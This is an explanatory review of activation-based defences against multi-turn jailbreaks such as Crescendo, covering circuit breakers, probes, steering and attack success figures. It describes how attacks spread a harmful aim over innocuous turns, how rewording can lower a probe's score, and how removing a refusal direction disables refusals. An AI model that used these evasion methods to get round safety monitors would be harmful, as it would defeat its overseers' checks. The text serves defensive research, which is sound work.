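# Defences against multi-turn jailbreaks that read or change a language model's internal activations

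## What a multi-turn jailbreak is, and where an activation-based defence acts

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an attack that gets a harmful answer anyway. A multi-turn jailbreak does this over several messages, none of which has to look harmful on its own. If the model can take actions, the attack may aim for a harmful action instead. One common defence is a second program that reads the user's messages or the model's replies and blocks some of them. An activation-based defence uses the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes between reading a message and writing the next token. The defence can check these numbers for signs of a jailbreak, or change them to make the model more likely to refuse.

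### How a harmful aim spreads over a conversation

The earliest automated attacks used a single prompt. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) includes GCG among them. GCG uses a model's gradients to search for a suffix that makes the model more likely to answer a harmful request affirmatively. The suffix may be gibberish, but the prompt still states the harmful request openly.

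A multi-turn jailbreak may contain no message that looks harmful on its own. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four turns. The user asks how a country defended itself in a twentieth-century war, then about its improvised defences, then about one improvised weapon, and finally how the soldiers made it. A student writing an essay could send all four messages, yet the last reply moves towards instructions that the same model refuses to give when asked for them outright.

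A filter that reads only the latest message gets a short question that uses a pronoun instead of naming the weapon. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) writes the model's reply at turn t as r_t = M(q_t | H_{t−1}), where q_t is the user's latest message and H_{t−1} is everything said before it. The filter inspects only q_t, but the reply also depends on H_{t−1}. Reading the whole conversation helps, though probably less than one would hope, because the conversation in this case resembles a plausible history lesson. A filter on the model's replies has to detect the point at which an account of wartime improvisation becomes a recipe.

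The attacker can also base later prompts on the model's earlier responses, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) includes in its definition of the attack. Crescendo, the published attack behind the example above, starts with harmless questions and builds on the model's replies, so much of the sensitive vocabulary comes from the model. If the model refuses, the attacker can go back a step and try another wording.

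### The 2024 study of human attackers

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues at Scale AI, 2024) drew attention to this weakness. In the study, experienced red teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults) tested four defences, all built on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. RR is the published version of circuit breakers, a fine-tuning method that moves a model's activations on harmful content away from their original direction. CYGNET is a closed product that uses the same idea. LAT (latent adversarial training) trains the model to withstand disturbances to its internal state, and DERTA trains it to stop and refuse even after it has begun a harmful reply.

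The attackers worked through a chat window and saw only text. Up to three people tried to elicit each of 240 behaviours from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and each person had 30 minutes per behaviour. Human reviewers checked the claimed successes, with GPT-4o as a final filter. For comparison, the study ran six automated single-turn attacks. The table gives attack success rates (ASR), the share of behaviours for which the study's judges accepted a jailbreak.

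| Defence | Human attackers, multi-turn | Best single automated attack | Any of the six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0.0% (developers' own test) | 0.0% (developers' own test) |

Robustness to automated attacks did not even predict the order. CYGNET had looked stronger than RR, and the human attackers broke it more often.

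It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from the conversation. Besides being run by people over several turns, the human attacks had a time limit instead of a step limit and allowed more than one try. Li and colleagues report that 91.62% of the successful HarmBench jailbreaks took more than one turn, but they did not test the same people with only one message, so the study does not control for human ingenuity. They warn against reading the figures as a one-to-one comparison. Some differences favoured the automated side, because two of the six automated attacks used the model's weights and gradients, which the humans never saw, and human jailbreaks had to pass a stricter review. It is safe to conclude that defences with single-digit scores on the usual tests failed against skilled people who could hold a conversation.

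### What later tests found

Zhang and colleagues reran five automated multi-turn attacks under the same conditions. Each attack had at most ten exchanges with the model and three retries per turn, with no restarts, and counted as a success only if three automated judges all agreed. Crescendo succeeded on 67.3% of 159 HarmBench behaviours against GPT-4o and 18.3% against the newer GPT-5. X-Teaming, which uses cooperating attacker models, had the highest success rate against GPT-5, at 25.2%, even with so few exchanges and retries. OpenAI has since released stronger models, and these figures do not apply to them.

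*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a larger collection of 10,389 multi-turn attacks covering 2,665 distinct harmful aims. Some categories of request that look benign in a single turn succeeded considerably more often over several turns. The overall success rates should be discounted somewhat because the pipeline kept conversations that had already worked on a panel of models.

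Some evidence also suggests that extra turns can help one kind of attack much more than others. *APort Vault* (2026) tested a payment agent, a model able to transfer money, and reports that forged data in one particular format produced 1 unauthorised transfer in 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. It also reports that other kinds of attack gained little or nothing from the extra turns, a difference that an average over all attacks would have hidden.

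### Activations, layers and directions

Inside the model, each token becomes a list of numbers, which each layer revises in turn. The list for a given token at a given layer is its activation, or hidden state. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list, so a reply of 200 tokens produces 200 such lists at every layer. Each layer also mixes in information from earlier tokens, so an activation late in a conversation depends on the whole conversation up to that point. This makes activations a natural place to look for an attack that no single message reveals, but the attack may not show up there. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that Crescendo tends to leave the final reply looking benign in the activations too.

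Since an activation is a list of numbers, one can treat it as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions and ask whether some property varies along a line in that space. Such a line is a direction. The usual recipe for finding one is simple. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, take harmful requests that a model refused and harmful requests that it answered, record the activation at the last token of each request, average each group, and subtract:

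d = μ(refused) − μ(answered)

The position of a new request with activation h is then (h − μ(answered)) · d, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products.

Suppose activations had only two entries, with an average of (1, 2) for answered requests and (4, 2) for refused ones. The direction is the difference between them, (3, 0). Measured along it from the answered average, a request at (2, 5) scores 3 and the average refused request scores 9, so the request is a third of the way towards refusal. Its second entry doesn't affect the score, even though it is far from both averages. A direction captures only one contrast, which depends on the examples used to compute it. When Zhao and colleagues compared harmless with harmful requests, all of which the model had answered, they obtained a separate direction for harmfulness.

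### Reading, changing, retraining

A defender can read activations with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations from labelled examples. The simplest kind multiplies each entry of the activation vector by a learned weight, sums the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. A monitor built on a probe raises a flag when the score passes a threshold, but doesn't change the model's output. The operator decides whether to block the reply, end the conversation or call in a person. A probe learns whatever separates its harmful examples from its harmless ones, so if the harmful examples are all single blunt requests, there is no particular reason to expect the same boundary to hold in the middle of a friendly conversation.

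Changing activations during inference, that is, while the model is producing its answer, is activation steering. In its basic form the defender adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + λv

The later layers then use h′ in place of h. If v points towards refusal, increasing λ makes the model more likely to refuse both harmful and harmless requests. A fixed λ applies the same steering strength to every input, but Zhao and colleagues compute the strength for each input from its position along the refusal and harmfulness directions. Reading or controlling a model through its activations is called representation engineering.

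The remaining option is to retrain the model before deployment so that harmful content produces different activations, as circuit breakers do. The retrained model runs with no extra step during the conversation, so this is not an inference-time defence. It matters here mainly as a comparison, and because a defender can add a monitor or steering on top of it.

Individual entries of an activation rarely mean anything by themselves, which makes both probing and steering harder. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network trained to re-express the activation in units that are easier to interpret. Its encode step computes f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), where W₁ and b₁ are learned and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The result is a list of feature strengths, often tens of thousands long, and training makes nearly all of them zero for any one token. The decode step computes ĥ = W₂f + b₂,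 which approximates the original activation as a sum of a few learned directions, one per active feature. Researchers read the texts on which a feature is active and give it a label such as "weapons" or "refusal". The label is an interpretation and may be wrong. A monitor can read f in place of h. To steer, the defender fixes a feature at a chosen value (clamping) and decodes. Because ĥ never equals h exactly, passing ĥ to the next layer changes the model's computation slightly even when no feature is clamped.

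### Who can use these defences

Reading or changing activations requires access to the model while it runs. The developer has this access, and so does a company that hosts an open-weight model on its own machines. A business that uses a model through an ordinary API receives text, perhaps with some token probabilities, and can only filter text. The attackers in the tests by Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues could not see activations, so a defender who reads them has information those attackers lack. This advantage shrinks when the weights are open, because an attacker can download a copy and study its activations before attacking the hosted version. Anyone who runs a private copy can also leave the defence out.

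### The measures, and what they hide

An ASR depends on who or what decides that an attack has succeeded. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had eight automated judges score the same 1,040 responses, all from a single-turn attack on two models. The judges' ASRs ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while one person's labels gave 4.2% and 5.0% for the two models. Two of the judges disagreed on whether the older or the newer model was more vulnerable. The ASR also changed with the scoring cutoff. On a scale from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave 4.6%, and counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%.

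Judges have even more room to disagree about multi-turn attacks, because a conversation can end in partial answers. Foot-In-The-Door, an attack that escalates by small steps, had an 86.8% success rate against GPT-4o under its own judge. When Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree on the same outputs, the rate fell to 17.6%. Requiring agreement can only lower a rate, but the size of the drop varied widely between attacks. Crescendo's rate fell only from 74.2% to 64.8%.

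Using one judge for everything does not fully solve the problem. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show why. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Then the expected result is

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

A judge can be equally accurate on two equally safe systems and still give them different attack success rates (ASRs), because it makes different mistakes on each. Suppose attacks succeed half the time against both systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. If it recognises 76% of the successful attacks on the first system and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones as successes, the measured ASR is 0.46. If those figures are 90% and 30% for the second system, the measured ASR is 0.60. A defence that changes the style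 of a model's replies, as steering may, could plausibly produce such a difference through the change in style alone.

The ASR also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a comparison in which one attack was allowed 392 sampled replies per request and its rival was allowed one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Retries and extra turns have a similar effect. In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026), for instance, an attack counts as successful if GPT-4.1-mini judges any reply within up to eight turns to be harmful, which is easier to achieve than a harmful final answer. Small samples also add noise. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that 10 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 30% to 70%. An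 ASR is therefore best compared with the undefended model's ASR in the same study.

One drawback of these defences is that they make mistakes on harmless inputs. A monitor's false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and this rate depends on whether one counts messages or whole conversations. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of messages would flag about 18% of harmless 20-message conversations if its errors were independent. Steering can cause over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, which researchers measure with questions that sound dangerous but are not. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, an existing steering method called InferAligner raised the average share of attacks that Llama-3.1-8B resisted from 38% to 72%, but lowered the share of harmless requests the model answered from 94% to 80%.

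AUROC measures how well a monitor separates harmful cases from harmless ones without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many harmful cases when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. For example, if the scores of harmful and harmless cases follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 catches about half of the harmful cases when it flags 1% of the harmless ones.

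## What activations show during a multi-turn attack

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared two published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one with circuit breakers and one without, to find out why circuit breakers failed in Li and colleagues' tests. They base their explanation on activations from the final reply, which look benign after a Crescendo attack. Studies that measured other parts of the input complicate this explanation, and they disagree about whether jailbreaks work by making the model represent a request as less harmful.

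### How circuit breakers work

A model trained to refuse can still write harmful text once an attacker gets past the refusal. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) try to disrupt this writing by retraining the model so that it no longer has the activations it originally had while producing harmful text, whatever prompt led to it.

The training uses two collections of text. One holds harmful replies with the requests removed, because a model that sees the request tends to refuse, and then it never enters the state that the training has to change. The other, the retain set, holds ordinary conversations, harmless questions that sound dangerous and, for Llama-3, some refusals. For harmful text, the method compares the activation h_old in a frozen copy of the model with h_new in the copy under training, and minimises

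L = ReLU(cos(h_old, h_new))

The cosine is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If h_old is (1, 0) and h_new is (0.6, 0.8), the loss is 0.6. The loss falls to 0 when h_new reaches (0, 1), and ReLU keeps it at 0 if h_new turns further from h_old. A second loss, used on the retain set, penalises any distance between h_old and h_new. Training begins with all the weight on the first loss and ends with the two weighted equally.

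When Bullwinkel and colleagues directly asked the retrained model for a post promoting self-harm, it produced a string of disconnected words and symbols. It politely refused four other direct requests.

Zou and colleagues tested the original and retrained Llama-3-8B on HarmBench requests, both plain and under nine kinds of single-turn attack. The average attack success rate was 38.1% for the original model and 3.8% for the retrained one. A classifier labelled the replies, and the researchers checked its labels by hand. The retrained model's general ability hardly changed, but its over-refusal rate on a set of user messages rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) argued in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that these claims may overstate the model's robustness. Zou and colleagues claimed robustness only for single-turn conversations. They also found that a model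 trained on one category of harm was less resistant to other categories when these were far from its training text, so the defence may also be weaker in conversations unlike any in the training set.

They also trained a probe on the same two collections to monitor replies. It read every token of a reply, and if it flagged any token, they replaced the reply with a refusal. With the threshold set to give the same 6.2% over-refusal, a small neural network used as the probe cut the average ASR over five settings from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. The attackers in this test did not know about the probe.

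### The same reply with more and less of its history

Bullwinkel and colleagues first measured how much protection circuit breakers still give under Crescendo. They chose ten objectives that both the original model and the one with circuit breakers are trained to resist, including a phishing email, a weapon manual and a guide to card fraud. For each model and objective, they ran 20 attacks with PyRIT, a tool in which one language model writes the attack and another scores the target's reply against written criteria. Each attack could use up to ten turns and backtrack up to ten times. Crescendo succeeded in 64.2% of attacks on the original model and 54.2% of attacks on the one with circuit breakers.

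The study is motivated by the gap between 54.2% and the 3.8% that Zou and colleagues reported, but the two figures come from different requests and judges. Circuit breakers cut the attack success rate by about nine-tenths in the single-turn tests and by about a sixth under Crescendo, relative to the undefended model in the same study. The results for individual objectives are less reliable. The rate for the weapon manual fell from 55.6% to 7.1%, while the rate for instructions on modifying a firearm rose from 52.9% to 62.5%. These rates aren't multiples of 5%, as they would be if all twenty attempts had been scored, so the count seems to omit some attempts.

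The automatic scorers' results did not always match the researchers' criteria for a successful jailbreak, so for the close analysis the researchers carried out five attacks by hand against the hardened model and checked that each met the criteria. The same conversations also jailbreak the original model.

Each of these conversations ends in a harmful reply, r_n. The researchers ran the finished text through the model again and recorded the activation of every token in r_n. They did this first with only the last user message in front of the reply, then with the last two turns, and so on up to the full conversation. In symbols, they read

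R(k, M, ℓ) = M^(ℓ)(x_k)[T]

where x_k is the text of the last k turns, ℓ is the layer of model M, and T is the set of positions that the final reply occupies. The words of the reply are the same every time, so any change in their activations must come from the text before them.

They trained a probe for each model to judge whether an activation looked harmful, using 2,400 prompt-and-reply pairs from each of Zou and colleagues' two collections. Each token of a reply was one example, labelled harmful or harmless according to the collection it came from. The probes classified 99.7% and 99.9% of held-out tokens correctly. These scores are probably slightly too high, because the random split seems to have been over tokens, which would put tokens from the same reply in both the training and the test data.

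The probes tended to label a smaller share of the tokens in the Crescendo replies as harmful when the context included more turns. The largest drop usually came between one turn and two. The firearm conversation was an exception, perhaps because the harmful data contains little like it. With the full conversation in the context, the replies were closer to the harmless data than to the harmful data in both models.

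Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that each Crescendo prompt lacks explicit harmful context, so the model's activations stay in a region where it normally complies. By the last turn, the model has everything it needs to write the harmful answer but still represents that answer as benign. Circuit breakers would then fail because they change activations in a different region.

The study is also close to an offline trial, on multi-turn attacks, of the monitor that Zou and colleagues tested, because its probes used the same training collections and a network of the same size. But the monitor acts on a single flagged token, so a reply in which few tokens look harmful could still trigger it.

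### Four versions of the context

The conversation history contains user messages, the model's earlier replies and the markers that separate them, any of which might change the activations. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared four versions of the context, again keeping the final reply fixed.

With the full conversation in place, the probes labelled few tokens harmful. The result was nearly identical when the researchers pasted the same history into one long user message, which removes the markers that identify the earlier replies as the model's. This suggests that the effect comes from the content of the context, not from its division into turns or from the model treating the earlier replies as its own. When the models generated new replies to the pasted version, the hardened model's reply was still harmful in four of the five cases. Pasting the history isn't a practical attack, because someone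 first has to write the model's half of the conversation.

In the third version, the researchers masked the model's earlier replies so that the final reply could not draw on them. The share of tokens labelled harmful rose in some conversations, including one about making an illegal drug, and changed much less in others. The model's earlier replies therefore help make the final reply look benign in some attacks, but they are not the whole explanation. Where masking changed little, Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the user's messages are the main cause.

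Finally, they replaced the conversation history with a direct statement of the harmful objective, and the share of tokens labelled harmful rose substantially every time. Mild wording alone therefore can't explain why the replies look benign, since the same words look harmful after a blunt request. The result also suggests that a probe on reply tokens partly measures the request that came before them. If so, an attacker can lower the probe's score by rewording the request, without making the answer less useful.

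Five conversations are weak evidence for a general account of multi-turn attacks. All five were successful Crescendo attacks, and both models belong to one family. Without failed attacks for comparison, the study cannot show that benign-looking activations caused the attacks to succeed. It also has no control in which unrelated harmless chat precedes the harmful reply, so some of the drop might come from having any earlier conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may detect some difference between the training data and Crescendo other than harmfulness.

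The study's plots call for particular caution because they reduce each activation from 4,096 numbers to two. They do this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. For the original model, those two components explain only 6.7% of the variance, so points that look close together may be far apart in the remaining dimensions. The probes used all 4,096 numbers, so their results do not have this problem.

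### Do jailbreaks lower perceived harmfulness?

An older hypothesis holds that jailbreaks stop a model from refusing a harmful request by lowering the request's perceived harmfulness. Perceived harmfulness here means how closely an activation lines up with a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) tested the hypothesis on seven chat models, using 352 harmful questions and 26 kinds of jailbreak. The study left out multi-turn jailbreaks, so its results apply to Crescendo only by analogy.

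They computed the harmfulness direction from harmful questions and harmless rewrites that kept most of the original words. They then compared activations at the end of each question with and without a successful jailbreak added. In most models, the activations aligned less with this direction when the jailbreak was added, though the change was much smaller in MPT 7B.

The size of the drop in perceived harmfulness did not predict how well a jailbreak worked. Asking for the answer as a poem produced one of the largest drops, but on Vicuna 13B it succeeded on only 32.7% of the questions. A role-play prompt produced a smaller drop on Qwen1.5 14B but succeeded on about 96%. If lower perceived harmfulness were the only mechanism, larger drops should coincide with higher success rates more consistently.

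A further test asked how much of a jailbreak's effect runs through the harmfulness direction. Ball and colleagues averaged the activation change that each kind of jailbreak causes and called the result a jailbreak vector. Subtracting the vector for one kind while the model ran stopped most attacks of the other kinds. They then removed the harmfulness component from each vector,

v′ = v − (v · u)u

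where u is the harmfulness direction scaled to length 1, and subtracted v′ instead. On Vicuna 13B, the share of previously successful attacks that still worked went from 2.3% with the full vectors to 48.0% with the reduced ones. On Llama-3-8B, with only 37 attacks, it went from 2.5% to 35.4%. The harmfulness component clearly mattered in these models. It was not everything, though, because random vectors of the same length left 66% and 85% of the attacks working. On MPT 7B removing the component made almost no difference.

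A direction computed at the end of a prompt, however, may capture the model's tendency to refuse as well as the harmfulness of the request. Ball and colleagues repeated the measurement with a direction averaged over all the tokens of the question, and found smaller drops in every model except MPT 7B. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined this distinction by reading activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the formatting tokens that the chat software adds after it. Harmful requests that the model answered grouped with harmful requests that it refused at the first point, but with harmless requests that it answered at the second. A model can therefore answer a request even when its activations contain a signal that the request is harmful.

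To check that the first signal concerned harmfulness, Zhao, Huang and colleagues followed each harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from no to yes. Pushing them along the refusal direction still tended to produce a no, as expected if that direction mainly makes the model decline. They also found that certain single-turn jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact.

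Two newer papers fit this account, though they too lack multi-turn evidence. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions differ most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and hypothesises that some jailbreaks suppress refusal there whether or not the harm signal is present. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a version of Llama-3-8B trained to have several refusal directions, prompt-based jailbreaks reduced alignment with five of them by 10–58%.

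### Harmfulness in the attacker's messages

Ball and Panickssery (2024) summarised an early version of their study online in *Jailbreak steering generalization*. A reader, George Ingebretsen, asked about multi-turn attacks and guessed that if an attacker spread the harm thinly enough across turns, the harmfulness signal would never reach the level that triggers a refusal. Bullwinkel and colleagues' results seem to fit this guess, but those results come from activations on the model's reply, not on the user's messages.

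In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters against Crescendo, X-Teaming and ActorAttack, which uses a network of related characters to approach the harmful goal. At each turn, they recorded the activation at the end of the attacker's message. They computed one harmfulness direction from goals stated outright in a single prompt, and another from the last turns of harmful and harmless conversations.

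The directions separated harmful from harmless conversations better at late turns than at early ones, especially the direction computed from multi-turn conversations. Separation was best in the middle and late layers and when the model had the whole history in context. According to Husieva and Alvarez, the model's representation of harmfulness grows stronger as the attack proceeds, but stays only weakly aligned with the direction that separates successful attacks from failed ones. They conclude that multi-turn attacks do not succeed by suppressing this representation.

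Bullwinkel and colleagues and Husieva and Alvarez asked different questions, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Bullwinkel and colleagues took a boundary learned from single-turn text and found that Crescendo replies fall on its harmless side. Husieva and Alvarez looked for a direction that separates harmful conversations from harmless ones, and their best one came from conversations. These findings can both hold if multi-turn attacks leave a detectable trace in a different place from single-turn attacks. A probe trained on multi-turn data may therefore succeed where one trained on single-turn data fails.

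There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The training goals came in pairs matched by topic, but the test goals did not. Many of the harmless test goals were everyday questions about things like cooking a turkey or restarting a computer. A direction that mostly tracked sensitive subject matter would separate these from the attacks quite well, and would separate them better as the attack approached its subject. Husieva and Alvarez themselves suggest that later messages may state the harmful aim more openly. A harder test would use harmless conversations on the same sensitive topics, which a deployed monitor would be most likely to flag by mistake.

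The direction also depended on the attack. The directions computed from Crescendo and ActorAttack were somewhat similar, while the one from X-Teaming was nearly orthogonal to both and transferred less well. A probe trained on one attack could therefore miss another. Putting the conversation into a single message generally weakened the separation that Husieva and Alvarez measured, but made almost no difference to the reply tokens in the earlier study. This may be because the boundaries between turns matter more when the model reads a message than when it writes an answer, but neither study tested that. All of this evidence is correlational, and none of it comes from models using tools or from attackers trying to avoid a probe.

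### Retraining on multi-turn attacks

If circuit breakers miss Crescendo because their training text contains nothing like it, one remedy is to add multi-turn attacks to that text. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that this worked, but the retrained models also refused many more harmless questions. The activations for harmless questions on sensitive topics, such as what a drug does to the body, were mixed in with those for the harmful examples, so training that moved the harmful activations also moved the harmless ones.

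X-Boundary keeps the two circuit-breaker losses, adds safe answers to such borderline questions to the retain set, and introduces a third loss:

L_s = ReLU(cos(h_new(refusal), h_old(borderline)))

Here h_new(refusal) is the activation for a refusal of a harmful request, and h_old(borderline) is the original activation for a borderline question with its safe answer. The loss uses refusals because the rest of the training moves most of the harmful activations towards them, so pushing refusals away from the borderline examples also separates harmful activations from borderline ones.

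Lu and colleagues added the components to Qwen2.5-7B one at a time. The first two columns of numbers show the attack success rate (ASR), and the last two show the over-refusal rate on two sets of harmless questions.

| Training | ActorAttack | Crescendo | OR-Bench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 62.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% |
| Circuit breakers, single-turn data | 63.0% | 30.0% | 6.7% | 9.2% |
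| With multi-turn data | 15.5% | 12.0% | 34.0% | 20.4% |
| With borderline questions | 15.5% | 16.0% | 6.3% | 18.0% |
| With the third loss (X-Boundary) | 17.5% | 16.0% | 5.3% | 10.4% |

Most of the protection against ActorAttack came from the multi-turn data, and the later steps mainly reduced over-refusal. The multi-turn data came from the same work as ActorAttack, so Crescendo is a better test of transfer to an unfamiliar attack. Single-turn data alone halved Crescendo's success rate, and adding the multi-turn data lowered it from 30% to 12%. The effect of single-turn data was much larger than Bullwinkel and colleagues found with Llama-3-8B, so the generalisation gap probably varies between models.

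On Llama-3-8B, X-Boundary and circuit breakers trained on multi-turn data both lowered Crescendo's success rate from 34% to 10%, but X-Boundary's over-refusal rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the circuit breakers', averaged over four tests. The undefended model's 34% is about half the 64.2% in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests. On a Llama-8B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, circuit breakers lowered ActorAttack's success rate only from 83.5% to 77.5%, while X-Boundary lowered it to 34.0%. Lu and colleagues used only existing attacks, so these figures don't measure how well X-Boundary would work against an attacker who knew about it and planned the conversation accordingly.

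## Controlled experiments with activation steering

Unlike X-Boundary and circuit breakers, activation steering needs no retraining, so a defender can adjust its strength or switch it off at any time. Most tests of steering as a jailbreak defence have used single-prompt attacks. Two studies from 2026 also tested multi-turn attacks, and in one, ordinary steering towards refusal gave little protection.

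### Adding a direction and removing it

AdaSteer's refusal direction is the difference between the average activations of refused and answered harmful requests. A more common steering vector compares refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones:

v = μ(refused harmful) − μ(answered harmless)

The defender adds a multiple of a steering vector v to the model's activation h at one or more layers, giving h′ = h + λv. The formula is the same if v comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature.

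Suppose activations had two entries, with an average of (5, 3) for refused requests and (2, −1) for harmless ones. Then v = (3, 4), which has length 5. Scaled to length 1, it becomes u = (0.6, 0.8), and h · u measures how far an activation lies along it. The harmless average scores 0.4 and the refused average 5.4. A jailbreak prompt at (2, 1) scores 2.0, nearer to the harmless average. With λ = 0.5, steering moves it to

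(2, 1) + 0.5 × (3, 4) = (3.5, 3)

which scores 4.5 and lies much closer to the refused average.

Instead of adding a direction, one can remove it by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it:

h″ = h − (h · u)u = (2, 1) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The new score is 0, as it would be for any starting activation. Addition shifts all activations by the same amount, so it preserves the differences between them, whereas removal erases their differences along u. Removing the refusal direction makes a model answer harmful requests, so this operation is mostly useful to attackers who have a copy of the weights and to researchers who study such attacks.

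### Why a constant push refuses harmless requests

The same push also moves harmless requests. In the example, λ = 0.5 moves the average harmless request from 0.4 to 2.9, halfway to the refused average. λ = 1 moves it all the way, because v is defined as the difference between the two averages. A constant push strong enough to stop jailbreaks will therefore tend to make the model refuse harmless requests too.

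Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, found that adding a refusal vector to the activations on every prompt made seven chat models refuse both harmful and harmless prompts more often. With the vector added, one small model refused to name two countries that use the euro.

Weaker steering makes a model refuse fewer harmless requests, but it also gives less protection. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), which scored steering methods on 15 metrics, reports that the intended effect and the side effects generally both grow as steering gets stronger. Later defences have mostly tried to avoid this trade-off by steering some inputs more than others.

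### Steering only when a condition holds

Conditional activation steering (CAST), the method that Lee and colleagues proposed, puts a gate in front of the refusal vector:

h′ = h + g(h) λv

The gate g(h) is 1 if the activation h passes a test and 0 otherwise. The test uses a condition vector c, which represents a class of prompts such as harmful requests. It computes the cosine between h and the part of h that lies along c, then compares the result with a threshold. If c = (1, 0) and h = (2, 1), the part along c is (2, 0) and the cosine is 0.89. For h = (1, 3), the cosine is 0.32, so a gate with a threshold of 0.8 would open only for the first activation. In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply a tanh function to the part along c, and in some layers the gate opens below the threshold instead of above it.

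They made the condition vector from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories, each paired with a harmless instruction from the public Alpaca collection. They averaged the activations over all tokens in each prompt, then took the direction along which the centred examples varied most. They searched over the training prompts to choose the layer, the threshold, and whether the gate opens above or below that threshold.

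The tests used 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that had not been used in this search. On Hermes 2 Pro, CAST raised the refusal rate from 19.3% to 83.3% for harmful prompts and from 1.0% to 2.4% for harmless ones. On Qwen 1.5, the rate rose from 45.8% to 90.7% for harmful prompts and from 0% to 2.2% for harmless ones. This is a large improvement over constant steering, but the harmful prompts were plain requests with no jailbreak added, and the experiment did not include multi-turn attacks or tools.

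The low over-refusal may not hold for other harmless prompts either, since the test prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training prompts. *AlphaSteer* (2025), which proposes a competing method, reports that CAST scored 0% on two sets of mathematics problems with every model tested. On Llama-3.1-8B, most of the problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused to solve them. A better threshold might have avoided this, but the result shows that a gate can fail badly on text unlike its training examples.

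### A strength for each request

AdaSteer replaces the gate with a strength that varies from one request to the next. Zhao and colleagues write the steered activation as

h′ = h + λ_r v_r + λ_c v_c

where v_r pushes towards refusal and v_c towards compliance. Each strength is a linear function of the request's position along one direction. For example, λ_r = w p + b, where p is the position along the refusal direction. To find w and b, they took harmful requests that the model had answered, increased the push until the model refused, and fitted a curve to the positions and the strengths needed. They fitted λ_c in the same way, using harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused and their positions along the harmfulness direction. A small set of jailbreaks, separate from the test set, served for final adjustments.

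Their measurements on Llama-3.1-8B show why the refusal direction alone is not enough. Ordinary instructions averaged −51 along it, while prompts from the GCG attack averaged −26. A rule based only on this direction would push ordinary instructions towards refusal slightly harder than the attack prompts. The harmfulness direction separated the groups, with averages between 6 and 18 for harmless requests and between −13 and −26 for jailbreaks. Harmless requests therefore received a much stronger push towards compliance, which cancelled the push towards refusal. Without the push towards compliance, the model resisted about as many attacks but answered only 74.4% of harmless requests, down from 97.8%.

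The main test used seven kinds of attack, including role-play, optimised text, ciphers and translation, and GPT-4o judged the replies. Zhao and colleagues report the share of attacks each model resisted, so the ASRs in this table are 100% minus that share, averaged over the seven attacks. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model did not fully answer.

| Model | Measure | No defence | CAST | AdaSteer |
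|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ASR | 62% | 37% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Over-refusal | 6% | 5% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ASR | 59% | 58% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Over-refusal | 5% | 4% | 9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | ASR | 70% | 66% | 14% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Over-refusal | 14% | 18% | 7% |

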